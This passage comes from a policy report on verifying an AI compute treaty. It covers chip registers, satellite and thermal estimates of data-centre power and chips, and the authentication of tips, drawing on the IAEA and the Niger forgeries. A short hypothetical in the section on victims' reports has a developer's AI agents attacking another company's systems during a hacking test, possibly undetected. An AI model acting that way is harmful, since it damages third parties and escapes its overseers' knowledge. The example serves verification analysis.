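The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out the full text of a possible treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that many of their numbers are best guesses.

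Under the draft treaty, any set of connected or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity would have to be in a declared facility. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would submit a register of these clusters, giving the location, type and quantity of the chips, how they are connected, and serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days.

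Governments would also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction. Without that rule, a government could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

Together, these reports would make it possible to calculate a balance of chips, as the IAEA does for plutonium. If a site's register shows 10,000 chips, and 600 then arrive and 100 go to certified destruction, the next register should show 10,500. The balance would miss chips that were never reported, so the draft also provides for tracking new chips from the factory to the data centre.

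The draft would also ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Before a run above 10^22 operations started, a government would have to report it and provide the training code, the training data and an estimate of the total computing. Data-centre operators might also have to declare what their chips are being used for, and the technical body could rerun some of this work to check the declaration. The reporting threshold is 10,000 times lower than the one in the American state laws, none of which requires developers to hand over training code or data.

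The paper sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents partly to make small violations slow. It estimates that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, but two years to reach 10^24. The low threshold makes it very hard to check from outside whether the register is complete. According to the paper, a data centre with 10,000 chips is probably still fairly easy to find, but it is unclear whether one with 1,000 is, and finding one with fewer than 100 is likely to be quite difficult. For small clusters, the register would depend on each government searching its own territory, using sales records and compulsory reporting by owners. The paper acknowledges that this may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own search.

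They also mention a staged alternative, in which governments would declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days, those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. The first declarations would then be the ones other governments could best check. But a government would also have more opportunity to hide chips before the later deadlines.

### A specimen declaration

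A usable declaration could be much shorter than the treaty's. Here is one covering October to December 2026 for the imaginary developer with a single data centre of 10,000 H100s.

| Field | Entry | Checkable by |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and landlord | Developer A; Landlord B | Outside records |
| Location | Coordinates and site boundary | Imagery |
| Buildings | One finished hall, 2,000 square metres | Imagery |
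| Cooling | Six rooftop cooling towers | Imagery |
| Generators on site | Six diesel generators of 2.5 megawatts each; no gas turbines | Imagery (number); outside records (rating) |
| Grid connection | 15 megawatts | Outside records |
| Electricity used in the quarter | 23,800 megawatt-hours | Outside records |
| Installed IT power | 10 megawatts; cooling and other overhead add 20% to the computers' consumption | Only access, for an exact figure |
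| AI chips installed | 10,000 H100s, with serial numbers in an annex | Only access |
| AI chips in storage | Nothing to declare | Only access |
| Use of chip time | Training 60%, inference 30%, idle 10% | Only access |
| Largest training run in the quarter | 1.5 × 10^25 operations | Only access |
| Other sites or rented chips | Nothing to declare | Imagery or outside records could disprove it; access to this site could not confirm it |

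The fields that require access to check are the most informative about AI development. Outside evidence still limits what the developer can plausibly enter in them, because the numbers have to be consistent with each other. The declared electricity use averages 10.8 megawatts. Subtracting the overhead leaves 9 megawatts for the computers, which is about what 10,000 H100s would use if they were busy 90% of the time.

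Suppose the utility's records showed 30,000 megawatt-hours instead. The computers would then have used about 11.3 megawatts on average, more than the declared installed power. The verifier could ask the developer whether the cooling is much less efficient than claimed or the building contains something like 2,300 extra chips.

A matching electricity figure would be weaker evidence, since the developer could have replaced some of its H100s with more efficient chips and gained capacity without drawing more power.

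Outsiders could also check the figure for the largest training run only roughly. At full theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s could perform about 8 × 10^25 operations in three months, so an outsider could reject a claim of 10^26. But the outsider could not tell whether the true figure was 1.5 × 10^25 or 0.9 × 10^25. That difference could decide whether a developer selling the model in Europe had to notify the European Commission.

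## What can satellite and aerial imagery show about an AI data centre?

A good satellite image can confirm the visible entries in the specimen declaration, such as the finished hall and its six cooling towers. An analyst can also use the image to roughly estimate installed IT power, because the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove the computers' heat. The analyst can then estimate the number of chips, but this takes much more guesswork.

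### Finding and recognising a site

The search for a data centre usually starts with an announcement, a news report or a social media post, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Analysts rarely find one by scanning images of a whole country. For example, Epoch AI's analysts had read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched a known Amazon data centre in Indiana.

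The main hall is not very distinctive, since warehouses also have big flat roofs. Epoch AI looks for three things around it:

- Cooling equipment usually stands beside the hall or on its roof, as rectangular units with fans on top.
- Backup generators, which mostly run on diesel, form rows of plain rectangular boxes along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- A substation, which connects the site to the grid, looks in the United States like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

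All three together are good evidence of a data centre. A building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a guide by a trained imagery analyst.

The features vary between countries and companies. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often inside buildings, and so are most chillers that use water. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

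How much an analyst can see depends on the image's resolution, which is the width of ground that one pixel covers.

| Resolution | What an analyst can make out | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | Cleared land, new buildings, completed roofs | Sentinel-2, a free European satellite service |
| 50 centimetres | Halls, substations, rows of generators, cooling towers | Commercial satellites |
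| 30 centimetres or finer | The number of fans on each cooling unit, including the small fans on air-cooled chillers | The sharpest commercial satellites, and aircraft |

A cooling-tower fan 5.5 metres wide spans about 18 pixels in an image with 30-centimetre resolution, but about half a pixel in a Sentinel-2 image. Sentinel-2 can therefore show large construction projects, but an analyst generally has to buy a sharper image to work out what is being built.

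Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to a guide by the Federation of American Scientists. Even at the lowest price, one pass over Texas would cost about $10 million. A government could afford that, but it would still need people or software to sort data centres from thousands of other industrial buildings. The Federation also doubts that analysts can reliably find even very large data centres without knowing where to look, because the buildings may look too generic. If that is right, finding an undeclared site depends heavily on tips, electricity records and other leads.

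### Dating construction and start-up

Imagery is most useful for following construction at a site the analyst already knows. Workers clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame, add a roof and walls, and then install cooling and electrical equipment. Each stage is visible from above. Pictures taken before the roof goes on can also show the floor layout, from which the analyst may be able to estimate how many rows of computer racks the hall will hold.

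An image gives only a limit on when something happened. If a roof is missing in an image from 1 March and present in one from 1 May, the builders finished it between those dates. Analysts can narrow the gap with images from Sentinel-2, which passes over often, as long as clouds do not block the view.

It is harder to tell when the computers start running, because the outside of the building may hardly change. Epoch AI relies on several signs:

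- Satellites often record different colours of light a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves coloured smears in the picture. At a Meta site in Utah, Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* describes such smears, together with cars parked at the entrances, as strong evidence that two buildings are operational.
- Water vapour may be visible above the cooling towers. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* gives this as the reason for assuming that a building in Nebraska was running in January 2023. The absence of vapour means less, because whether it condenses depends on the weather.
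- A lack of parked cars suggests that the staff have not moved in. Epoch AI's *Google Council Bluffs (East)* notes that one building in Iowa had all its generators and cooling towers by the end of August 2024, but work was continuing and almost nobody had parked there. Epoch AI dates its operation to 19 November.

Cars alone show only that people are at the site, and moving fans do not show how many computers are on. Sometimes there is no direct sign that a building is operating, so Epoch AI has to assume a start date from the state of the building. It assumed that the first building at one Google site began operating six months after the roof was complete. In March 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed four buildings in Texas as roofed and structurally complete but not yet confirmed as operational. A verifier using these methods could easily be wrong by a few months about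 when a hall began operating.

### From cooling fans to megawatts

Epoch AI estimates power in two steps:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

A cooling unit's capacity is the amount of heat it can remove. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity closely follows a few visible features, such as the number and diameter of the unit's fans and its floor space. An analyst can therefore identify the type of equipment, measure it in the image and estimate its capacity.

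The formula includes the cooling overhead because power supplies and lights also give off heat. Without it, the formula would count all the heat as coming from the computers.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the total energy a data centre uses over some period divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. A PUE of 1.2 means that for every 100 units of energy the IT equipment uses, the site uses another 20 for cooling and everything else. Peak PUE is the same ratio for the site's maximum power, and it tends to be slightly higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

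In an image of one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. It used its model to estimate their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower.

A permit document lists the capacity of the same towers as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat. The permit figure is therefore equivalent to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 megawatts. The estimate from the image was less than 1% below this.

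The permit confirms the cooling capacity of the towers, but not the power of the computers. The total cooling capacity should lie between the site's IT power and its total power, so with a peak PUE of 1.2, these towers could serve between about 175 and 210 megawatts of IT equipment. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the first building at the site at 79 megawatts of IT power, and the whole site at 237 megawatts. Google may have installed spare towers so that it can shut some down for repairs, or left room for hotter chips later. Epoch AI also used regulatory filings for this site, which presumably led to the lower figure. An analyst with only the image could have counted every fan correctly and still overestimated the computing power by a factor of two.

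### From megawatts to chips

The next formula turns IT power into a number of chips:

Chip quantity = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Chip power is the maximum power one AI chip draws, which manufacturers usually publish. Server overhead covers the other parts of the server, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. IT overhead covers IT equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14. For the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet holding 72 Nvidia B200 chips, the product of the two overheads is 1.74.

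Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin is one example. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts its current IT power at 369 megawatts and estimates that it uses B200s. In these cabinets a B200 draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts, so each chip accounts for 1.2 × 1.74 = 2.09 kilowatts of IT power. At that rate, 369 megawatts would supply about 177,000 chips. Each performs roughly as well as 2.5 H100s, so the total is about 446,000 H100-equivalents, which matches Epoch AI's published figure. At full theoretical speed, they would pass 10^27 operations, the loosest of the treaty limits mentioned earlier, in about 13 days, so a three-month error in the start-up date would matter a great deal.

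Epoch AI compares chips by their speed in an 8-bit number format, which it believes most of the largest training runs now use. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in this format. That is twice the rate used to calculate the training times in earlier sections, so those times would halve for a developer that trains in 8 bits.

The estimated number of chips also depends on the overhead assumed. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so with the same factor of 1.74 it would need about 1.2 kilowatts. The specimen declaration's 10 megawatts would then supply about 8,200 H100s, instead of the 10,000 implied by the round figure of one kilowatt per chip. A verifier would need to establish the right overhead before accusing anyone of a discrepancy of that size.

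The type of chip is the weakest input, because it isn't visible in the image. Epoch AI usually infers it from which chips the company owned at the time, assuming that chips go into service about three months after their sale. It gives three Google sites, Papillion, Omaha and Council Bluffs (East), the same IT power of 237 megawatts, but credits them with about 101,000, 199,000 and 339,000 H100-equivalents respectively, presumably because it thinks they contain different generations of chips. If Google replaced the older chips at Papillion with recent ones, the site's computing capacity could triple without any change to its cooling towers.

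### How wrong the estimates can be

The cooling model's estimates could in principle be too high or too low by a factor of two, because the same equipment can remove more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI says it has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. When it compared the model's estimates with other reference values, such as estimates based on a known number of chips, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

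Those results probably overstate the model's accuracy. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest error was greater at first, and that it then tuned the model partly on the same reference data. A fairer test would use buildings left out of the tuning. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so agreement with them does not prove that either figure is right.

Epoch AI thinks 80% of its final estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure should lie between about 71 and 140 megawatts four times out of five. This is precise enough to expose a developer that declares 100 megawatts and builds 300, but it is unlikely to expose one that builds 120.

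The error can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. When Epoch AI first analysed Fairwater, it mistook the air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The two are easy to confuse from above. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center* describes 172 fans at Fairwater, each 20 feet (about 6 metres) across, close to the size of the fans on Omaha's towers. But Fairwater's fans cool water in a closed loop, without evaporation, so each removes much less heat than a fan of the same size on an evaporative tower.

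Epoch AI caught the mistake because 1.5 gigawatts was unrealistic for a building of that size. A misidentification that led to a believable number would have been harder to notice. Epoch AI bases its current figure for Fairwater on imagery, company disclosures, regulatory filings and information about chips, and does not list the cooling model among its sources.

Forecasts are even less certain. In November 2025, Epoch AI projected in *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) that the site would draw 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027, and warned that this was more speculative than its other estimates. Epoch AI now expects 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, or about 2.7 gigawatts in total at a peak PUE of 1.2. Microsoft may have changed its plans, or Epoch AI may have come to understand them better, and images of the building site cannot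 show which.

### Horinger, where permits are scarce

Outside the United States, analysts often have fewer public documents to correct their reading of the imagery. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, China, is a good test case. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* is based on seven high-resolution images, free Sentinel-2 images, the cooling model, some company statements and information about Huawei's chips.

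The workers began clearing three areas in October 2023. Epoch AI set one of them aside because its buildings lack the heavy cooling that AI chips need, and then followed the others building by building:

- Building 1 was structurally complete by February 2025. In June, coloured smears on the cooling-tower fans indicated that it was running.
- Building 4 had cooling towers in March 2026, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was visible. By 12 May, its fans were moving and there were cars outside.
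- Building 5 was running by 18 August 2026.
- Building 2 looked nearly finished in August. A local government announcement then referred to a completion filing in September, and Epoch AI added three months for installing the servers, which gives an estimated start in late December.

It estimates from this that the three buildings in operation have 170 megawatts of IT power and the computing capacity of about 81,000 H100s. Building 2 would raise the power to 216 megawatts.

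Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish-language account of the same research, gives the four buildings a capacity of 286 megawatts. An adjustment for empty racks probably explains the difference. Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger data-centre zone, and 76% of 286 is about 217. If Huawei's own buildings were full, the site would have roughly a third more computing capacity than Epoch AI estimates.

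Epoch AI compared its estimate of 286 megawatts with the capacity of the site's substation, which is 304 megawatts, and its backup generators, which is 230 megawatts. Both are reasonably close to the estimate. The lower generator capacity is not a concern, because some operators install less backup power than a site needs at its peak. These comparisons make a large error in the power estimate less likely, but they don't confirm anything about the chips.

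Epoch AI had to infer those from Huawei's sales, and estimates that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. With that mix, Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,200 at Fairwater. If Huawei had secretly filled the halls with recent Nvidia chips, the same buildings could hold two and a half times the computing capacity. That seems unlikely for Huawei, which makes its own chips, but the chip type would be much less certain for a Chinese company that buys them.

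### How much of the world's compute analysts have found

On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI estimates both the computing capacity at each known site and the total capacity of all AI chips sold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a September figure of 44%, across 86 sites. Both figures are a big advance on the 15% of chips that Koopmanschap and Barten reported, although that percentage measures something different.

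On the central estimate, more than half of the world's AI compute is at sites Epoch AI has not identified. Much of it is probably not hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on large sites, covers the United States better than other countries, and mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute. Some of these could still be large by a verifier's standards. At Fairwater's ratio of chips to power, a 100-megawatt site would have the capacity of about 120,000 H100s, twelve times that of the data centre in the specimen declaration.

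The 45% describes what one organisation has catalogued so far, mostly at sites whose owners were not trying to conceal them, so it does not measure *d*, the probability of finding a hidden site in the earlier formula. To measure *d*, someone could choose a region where the electricity company knows every large customer, give analysts only the imagery and count how many of the data centres they find.

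### The dispute over imagery's usefulness

In late 2024, AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their argument, it is difficult to determine the number and type of chips or the power consumption from an image.

According to the federation's guide, ordinary satellite images cannot show chips or anything else indoors, but they can provide independent evidence of construction progress and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of a site's capacity. The guide's main evidence is two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, where overhead images contradicted a company's announcement or showed more turbines than a permit allowed.

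The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different tasks in mind. Heim and Pilz wanted to know how much computing power there is and where it is going. Their doubts about chips are well founded for that purpose, since the figures for Horinger and the three Google sites depend on assumptions about chip types that nobody could check from an image. A verifier checking a declared site has an easier task, because a clear mismatch between the image and the declaration is useful even if nobody can tell how many chips are inside.

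Epoch AI's work has weakened their objection about power without removing it. Analysts can now estimate how much power a site is equipped to use, usually to within about 40%, but this doesn't show how much it actually consumes on a given day.

### Thermal and radar images

Thermal images could help with that, because they record, by day and night, the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. Free thermal images have long been too coarse to be much use for studying single pieces of equipment. On 30 March 2026, the British company SatVu launched HotSat-2, a sharper satellite with a resolution of 3.5 metres. In The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026), SatVu's chief executive compares it with the American and European public programmes: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building."

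Such a satellite measures the temperature of roofs, walls and outdoor equipment, so the article's headline overstates what it does. An analyst may be able to infer from those temperatures what is happening inside. At a resolution of 3.5 metres, one of Omaha's cooling fans would cover about two pixels. That resolution might be enough to distinguish a row of working towers from an idle one, but it is too coarse to pick out the small fans on an air-cooled chiller.

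Published results from HotSat-2 mostly concern other industries. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents images of a refinery in Cuba, a site in India and a gas plant in Australia. The satellite photographed the Cuban refinery two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude oil. If an analyst could detect a data centre starting up in the same way, thermal images would help close the gap of several months in the start-up dates. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reported the start of commercial service on 29 June. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalogue page for buyers of satellite images, includes a sample picture of a data centre in Abilene, Texas, without a measurement of the site's power.

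SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* makes larger claims, suggesting that customers can see whether a whole facility is live and whether its heat fits the operator's stated capacity. SatVu's best-known example is an image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that mines bitcoin. SatVu (2025) said the image revealed "near-real-time activity", but it most likely dates from 2023, before the company's first satellite failed, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*.

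It is also hard to estimate a data centre's power use from a thermal image. An evaporative cooling tower releases much of its heat in water vapour, so its surfaces may be only slightly warm while it removes tens of megawatts. Wind cools equipment, sunshine warms it, and a shiny roof reflects the cold sky and looks colder than it is. An analyst would need to calibrate the images at sites with known electricity use, in different weather and for each type of cooling. Until someone publishes such a calibration, thermal satellites are better suited to showing that equipment is running than to measuring how much power it uses.

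Drones can take much sharper thermal pictures. SynMax, a company that sells data on construction projects, flew one over two Microsoft projects in Virginia on 16 December 2025. An industry database gave a start-up date of 28 November, but SynMax's *Vulcan Holiday Update* reports that the drone found active construction. SynMax also flew over Fairwater in August 2026. Microsoft had declared its first facility there fully operational, but the same database still listed two of the facility's halls as under construction. A foreign verifier could not count on using drones, because they have to fly close to the site. The operator would generally need the host government's permission, which a government with something to hide could refuse.

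Radar satellites do not need permission to pass overhead, and they can take images through cloud and in darkness because they send out their own microwaves and record the echoes. This should make them useful for following construction where cloud blocks optical images for weeks. However, radar does not measure heat, and a cooling tower gives much the same echo whether or not it is cooling working computers. The Federation of American Scientists leaves both thermal and radar imagery of data centres to future research. For now, the evidence that radar would be useful comes mainly from its record with other kinds of construction.

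## What can outside reports add, and how are they authenticated?

Outside reports can reveal which chips are in a data centre and what they are doing, which satellite images cannot show. Some of what suppliers know about their shipments, and engineers about the models they trained, reaches outsiders through leaks, news stories and tips to governments. Before relying on such a report, a verifier has to establish that it is genuine and that its source had access to the information.

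### Who knows what

| Source | What it is placed to know | Likely motive | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other governments' intelligence services | Secret purchases, hidden sites, private communications | Putting pressure on a rival | Reading ambiguous evidence as proof of what they already suspect |
| Chip and equipment suppliers | Type, number and first buyer of what they sold | Protecting sales; avoiding blame for illegal exports | Assuming that the first buyer is the final user |
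| Utilities | Size of the connection and electricity used | Keeping a large customer | Missing power that the site generates itself |
| Employees | Chips, training runs, internal test results | Conscience, or a grievance | Generalising from one team or from old knowledge |
| Journalists | Accounts and documents from several sides | Publishing first | Relying on anonymous sources who have their own aims |
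| Research groups | Patterns across many public records | Reputation; influence on policy | Treating an assumption in a model as an observation |
| Victims of incidents | What happened on their own systems | Warning others; limiting their own blame | Misidentifying who was responsible |

Intelligence services commonly grade a source's reliability separately from the credibility of what it reports, partly because a source's motives don't determine whether its report is accurate. A chipmaker that wants to embarrass a competitor may be right about where the competitor's chips went, and a utility with no reason to mislead anyone can still understate a data centre's power use if the site has its own gas turbines, which the utility doesn't meter.

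In the specimen declaration, the number of chips and the use of chip time were among the entries that only access could confirm. Good evidence about these could come from a supplier's invoices, which would show how many chips were sold, and from an employee's account of how chip time was used. Outside reports can therefore provide evidence about some of the most informative entries, although much less reliably than an inspector could.

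Research groups usually have to work from other people's statements. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, examined a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made AI chips. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H800. That ruled out Huawei's newer chips, which have at least 112 gigabytes, and suggested the 64-gigabyte Ascend 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that training on such chips would have taken about 33 days, which is believable. But the main inputs came from Meituan and Huawei, and no outsider has counted the chips, so the calculation shows only that the story is consistent.

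### How the IAEA handles a tip

The IAEA receives third-party information only when someone volunteers it. It was receiving around 150 reports a year about nuclear-related purchases that a government or supplier had refused, compared with about 700,000 entries in states' own accounting reports (IAEA, 2014). Governments also pass on what their intelligence services have collected.

Specialists then validate the information. With a scientific article, for example, they ask whether the journal is reputable, whether the results contain technical flaws, and whether any of the work is relevant to safeguards. They drop irrelevant items and compare the rest with everything else the agency holds on the state.

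If a question remains, the IAEA always raises it with the state first, and this usually resolves the concern. It reports that some tips were accurate and others lacked credibility, but gives no figures for either.

Asking the state first is fair, since it may have an innocent explanation that no one else can supply, but it also warns a state that has something to hide. The warning would matter more for AI than for plutonium, which leaves particles that inspectors can find long afterwards. A developer could move chips out of an undeclared hall in days, and swipe samples from the hall's surfaces would not show that they had been there. A verifier with a tip about such a hall would be wise to order satellite images and obtain electricity records before asking the developer.

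### The forged Niger documents

In 2002, the American and British governments alleged that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, presumably for nuclear weapons. According to the American broadcaster VOA, the main evidence about Niger was a set of documents describing an agreement to sell Iraq uranium between 1999 and 2001. President George W. Bush included the allegation in his State of the Union address in January 2003.

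The IAEA had inspectors in Iraq at the time. It first asked for the documents in September 2002, according to Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium*, and the United States handed them over the following February. Jacques Baute, who led the agency's Iraq team, established within hours, using a few Google searches, that they were crude forgeries. Louis Charbonneau, who covered the inspections for Reuters, describes this in BusinessLIVE (2023).

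The agency compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. Sources told CNN (2003) that one letter bore a "childlike" signature that was clearly not the president's. Another, dated October 2000, was on the notepaper of a military government from the 1980s, and its supposed signatory had not been foreign minister for 14 years. On 7 March 2003 the agency's Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were "not authentic", a conclusion outside experts shared.

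The US State Department's intelligence bureau had already called the claims "highly dubious", according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), a memo dated 11 March, did not dispute ElBaradei's conclusion. It added that the documents came from a foreign government and that the United States had expressed concern about their veracity when it passed them on. The administration did not publicly acknowledge the problems until July, four months after it invaded Iraq.

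The main lesson is that a verifier needs the original evidence. For about five months, the IAEA knew what the documents were supposed to show but could not test them. Once it had the documents, it could refute them almost immediately. ElBaradei said that "a number of states" had provided them, but copies of the same forgery from several governments are no stronger evidence than a single copy.

The case also makes authentication look easier than it usually is, because the forgers were careless. If they had used the right notepaper and named the right minister, the documents might have passed all of these checks. The agency would then have had to look for traces that a real sale should have left, such as payments, shipments or missing output from Niger's mines. A verifier who received a leaked invoice for 2,000 undeclared AI chips would need the same two kinds of check. They could examine the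 format and serial numbers to help judge whether the invoice was genuine, then use shipping records and the buyer's electricity use to look for evidence that the chips were delivered and installed.

Exposing a forgery removes a piece of evidence but doesn't prove that the claim it supported is false. ElBaradei called the specific allegations unfounded but said the agency would examine any new evidence that Iraq had tried to import uranium.

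Genuine evidence can mislead too. In the same period, American officials told the IAEA that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes were real, but the agency's experts concluded that they weren't useful for a nuclear weapons programme. Checking signatures wouldn't have caught that mistake, because finding it required an understanding of centrifuges.

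### Can states use tips to steer an agency?

Some governments worry that powerful states could use tips to direct the IAEA against their rivals. NTI's *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020), a set of papers by American and Russian experts, describes how some governments raised concerns around 2012 about the use of outside information in evaluating states as a whole. Some warned that this approach could lead the agency to biased and politically motivated conclusions.

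Under the IAEA's approach, a tip can start an inquiry but cannot decide its outcome. Crisis Group reports that Yukiya Amano, a later Director General, insisted that the agency "does not take any information at face value". The chairs of the expert dialogue similarly write that agency staff may use outside information to plan their work, but that the conclusions rest on findings from the agency's own activities.

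The Niger case supports this reply, since the agency publicly rejected evidence from its most powerful member on the eve of a war. But the reply mainly addresses false tips, and a government can also steer an agency with true ones. Suppose two states each have five undeclared sites, and a foreign intelligence service reports all five in one state and none in the other. Every report could pass validation, and the agency would still have a badly distorted picture of how the two states' compliance compared.

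Some of the experts suggested a standard protocol for receiving outside information. It would help if the protocol included a record of who supplied each tip, whom it concerned and whether it proved correct. The agency could then identify suppliers that were often wrong or reported on only one group of states, and search more carefully where nobody was sending tips. It would probably need to treat AI companies the same way as governments, because a developer could burden a competitor with inquiries with almost no effort.

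The NTI papers also recommend that the agency describe the information behind its conclusions to its board and be ready to defend it in open discussion. This is hard to reconcile with protecting informants, because the details that help an accused state answer the charge also help it work out who talked. The IAEA gives such information only to staff who need it for their work, and keeps it on a separate network.

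### Collecting open sources systematically

The IAEA also searches for information on its own, because a verifier that only waits for tips depends on whoever chooses to send them. Its Open Source Information System is an internal database that uses a list of nuclear keywords to collect news, government publications, company announcements, scientific papers, blogs and social media posts. It can also collect photographs, video and audio. Krawec explains that new material arrives twice a day. The software tags each item with the country, facility, publisher and stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and an AI model predicts how relevant the item is.

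Analysts then confirm or discard each item and correct the tags. Each analyst covers a group of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day on this work. The items they keep feed into the annual review of each state.

Krawec's proposed public database for AI would work similarly, with tags for country, company, model and type of hardware. It would collect leaks and social media posts as well as official records and announcements. She rates it highly feasible but accepts that its coverage would be "unavoidably incomplete".

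That rating seems right for building the database, but running it might be harder than the IAEA's experience suggests. Few documents mention uranium enrichment in passing, but ordinary business news often mentions chips and data centres, so analysts would probably have to discard far more irrelevant material. A public database would also attract planted stories, and developers could use it to see what outsiders had noticed. The database would need to record where each claim originated to be of much use for verification.

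### Reports from victims of an incident

A victim's report can expose something that the developer responsible doesn't yet know. Suppose a company that hosts AI models announces that someone has attacked its systems. Four days later, a developer discovers that its own AI agents carried out the attack during a test of their hacking skills. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running programs.)

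During those four days, the outside world would know about the attack but not who was behind it. If someone then asked the developer to declare any serious incidents involving its models, it could leave this one out in good faith. A declaration can therefore be incomplete even if the developer is honest, and an outside report may be the first sign of the omission.

Victims are well placed to show that an attack took place because they hold the records of their own systems, but they can rarely prove who did it. In this example, the link to the developer depends on the developer's investigation, and an outside investigator could hardly reconstruct what the agents did without the developer's records. Victims also report only what they notice. If the agents had broken in undetected, or had misbehaved only inside the developer's systems, nobody outside would have had anything to report.

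### What chips did DeepSeek use?

American export controls restrict which Nvidia chips the Chinese developer DeepSeek can buy, so its statements about hardware attract close attention. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of that generation. The two figures could both be right, because DeepSeek reported the chips used for one training run, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips available to the company. Many people nevertheless took them as contradictory.

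A more serious conflict arose in February 2026, when a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, a newer generation of Nvidia chips that the United States did not allow the company to buy. The official offered no evidence that outsiders could test.

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model on 24 April and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascend chips. As Cunningham points out, "training" covers both pre-training, the long and expensive initial run, and the less demanding stages that follow. Huawei did not specify in its statement which stage had used its chips.

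The latest evidence is a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting, which circulated in July 2026. In it, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused its next fundraising round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests that the leak came from a real meeting, but it doesn't authenticate every line of the transcript. Liang also had a reason to convince investors that his company had enough chips, and the allocated chips may not all have been installed and running.

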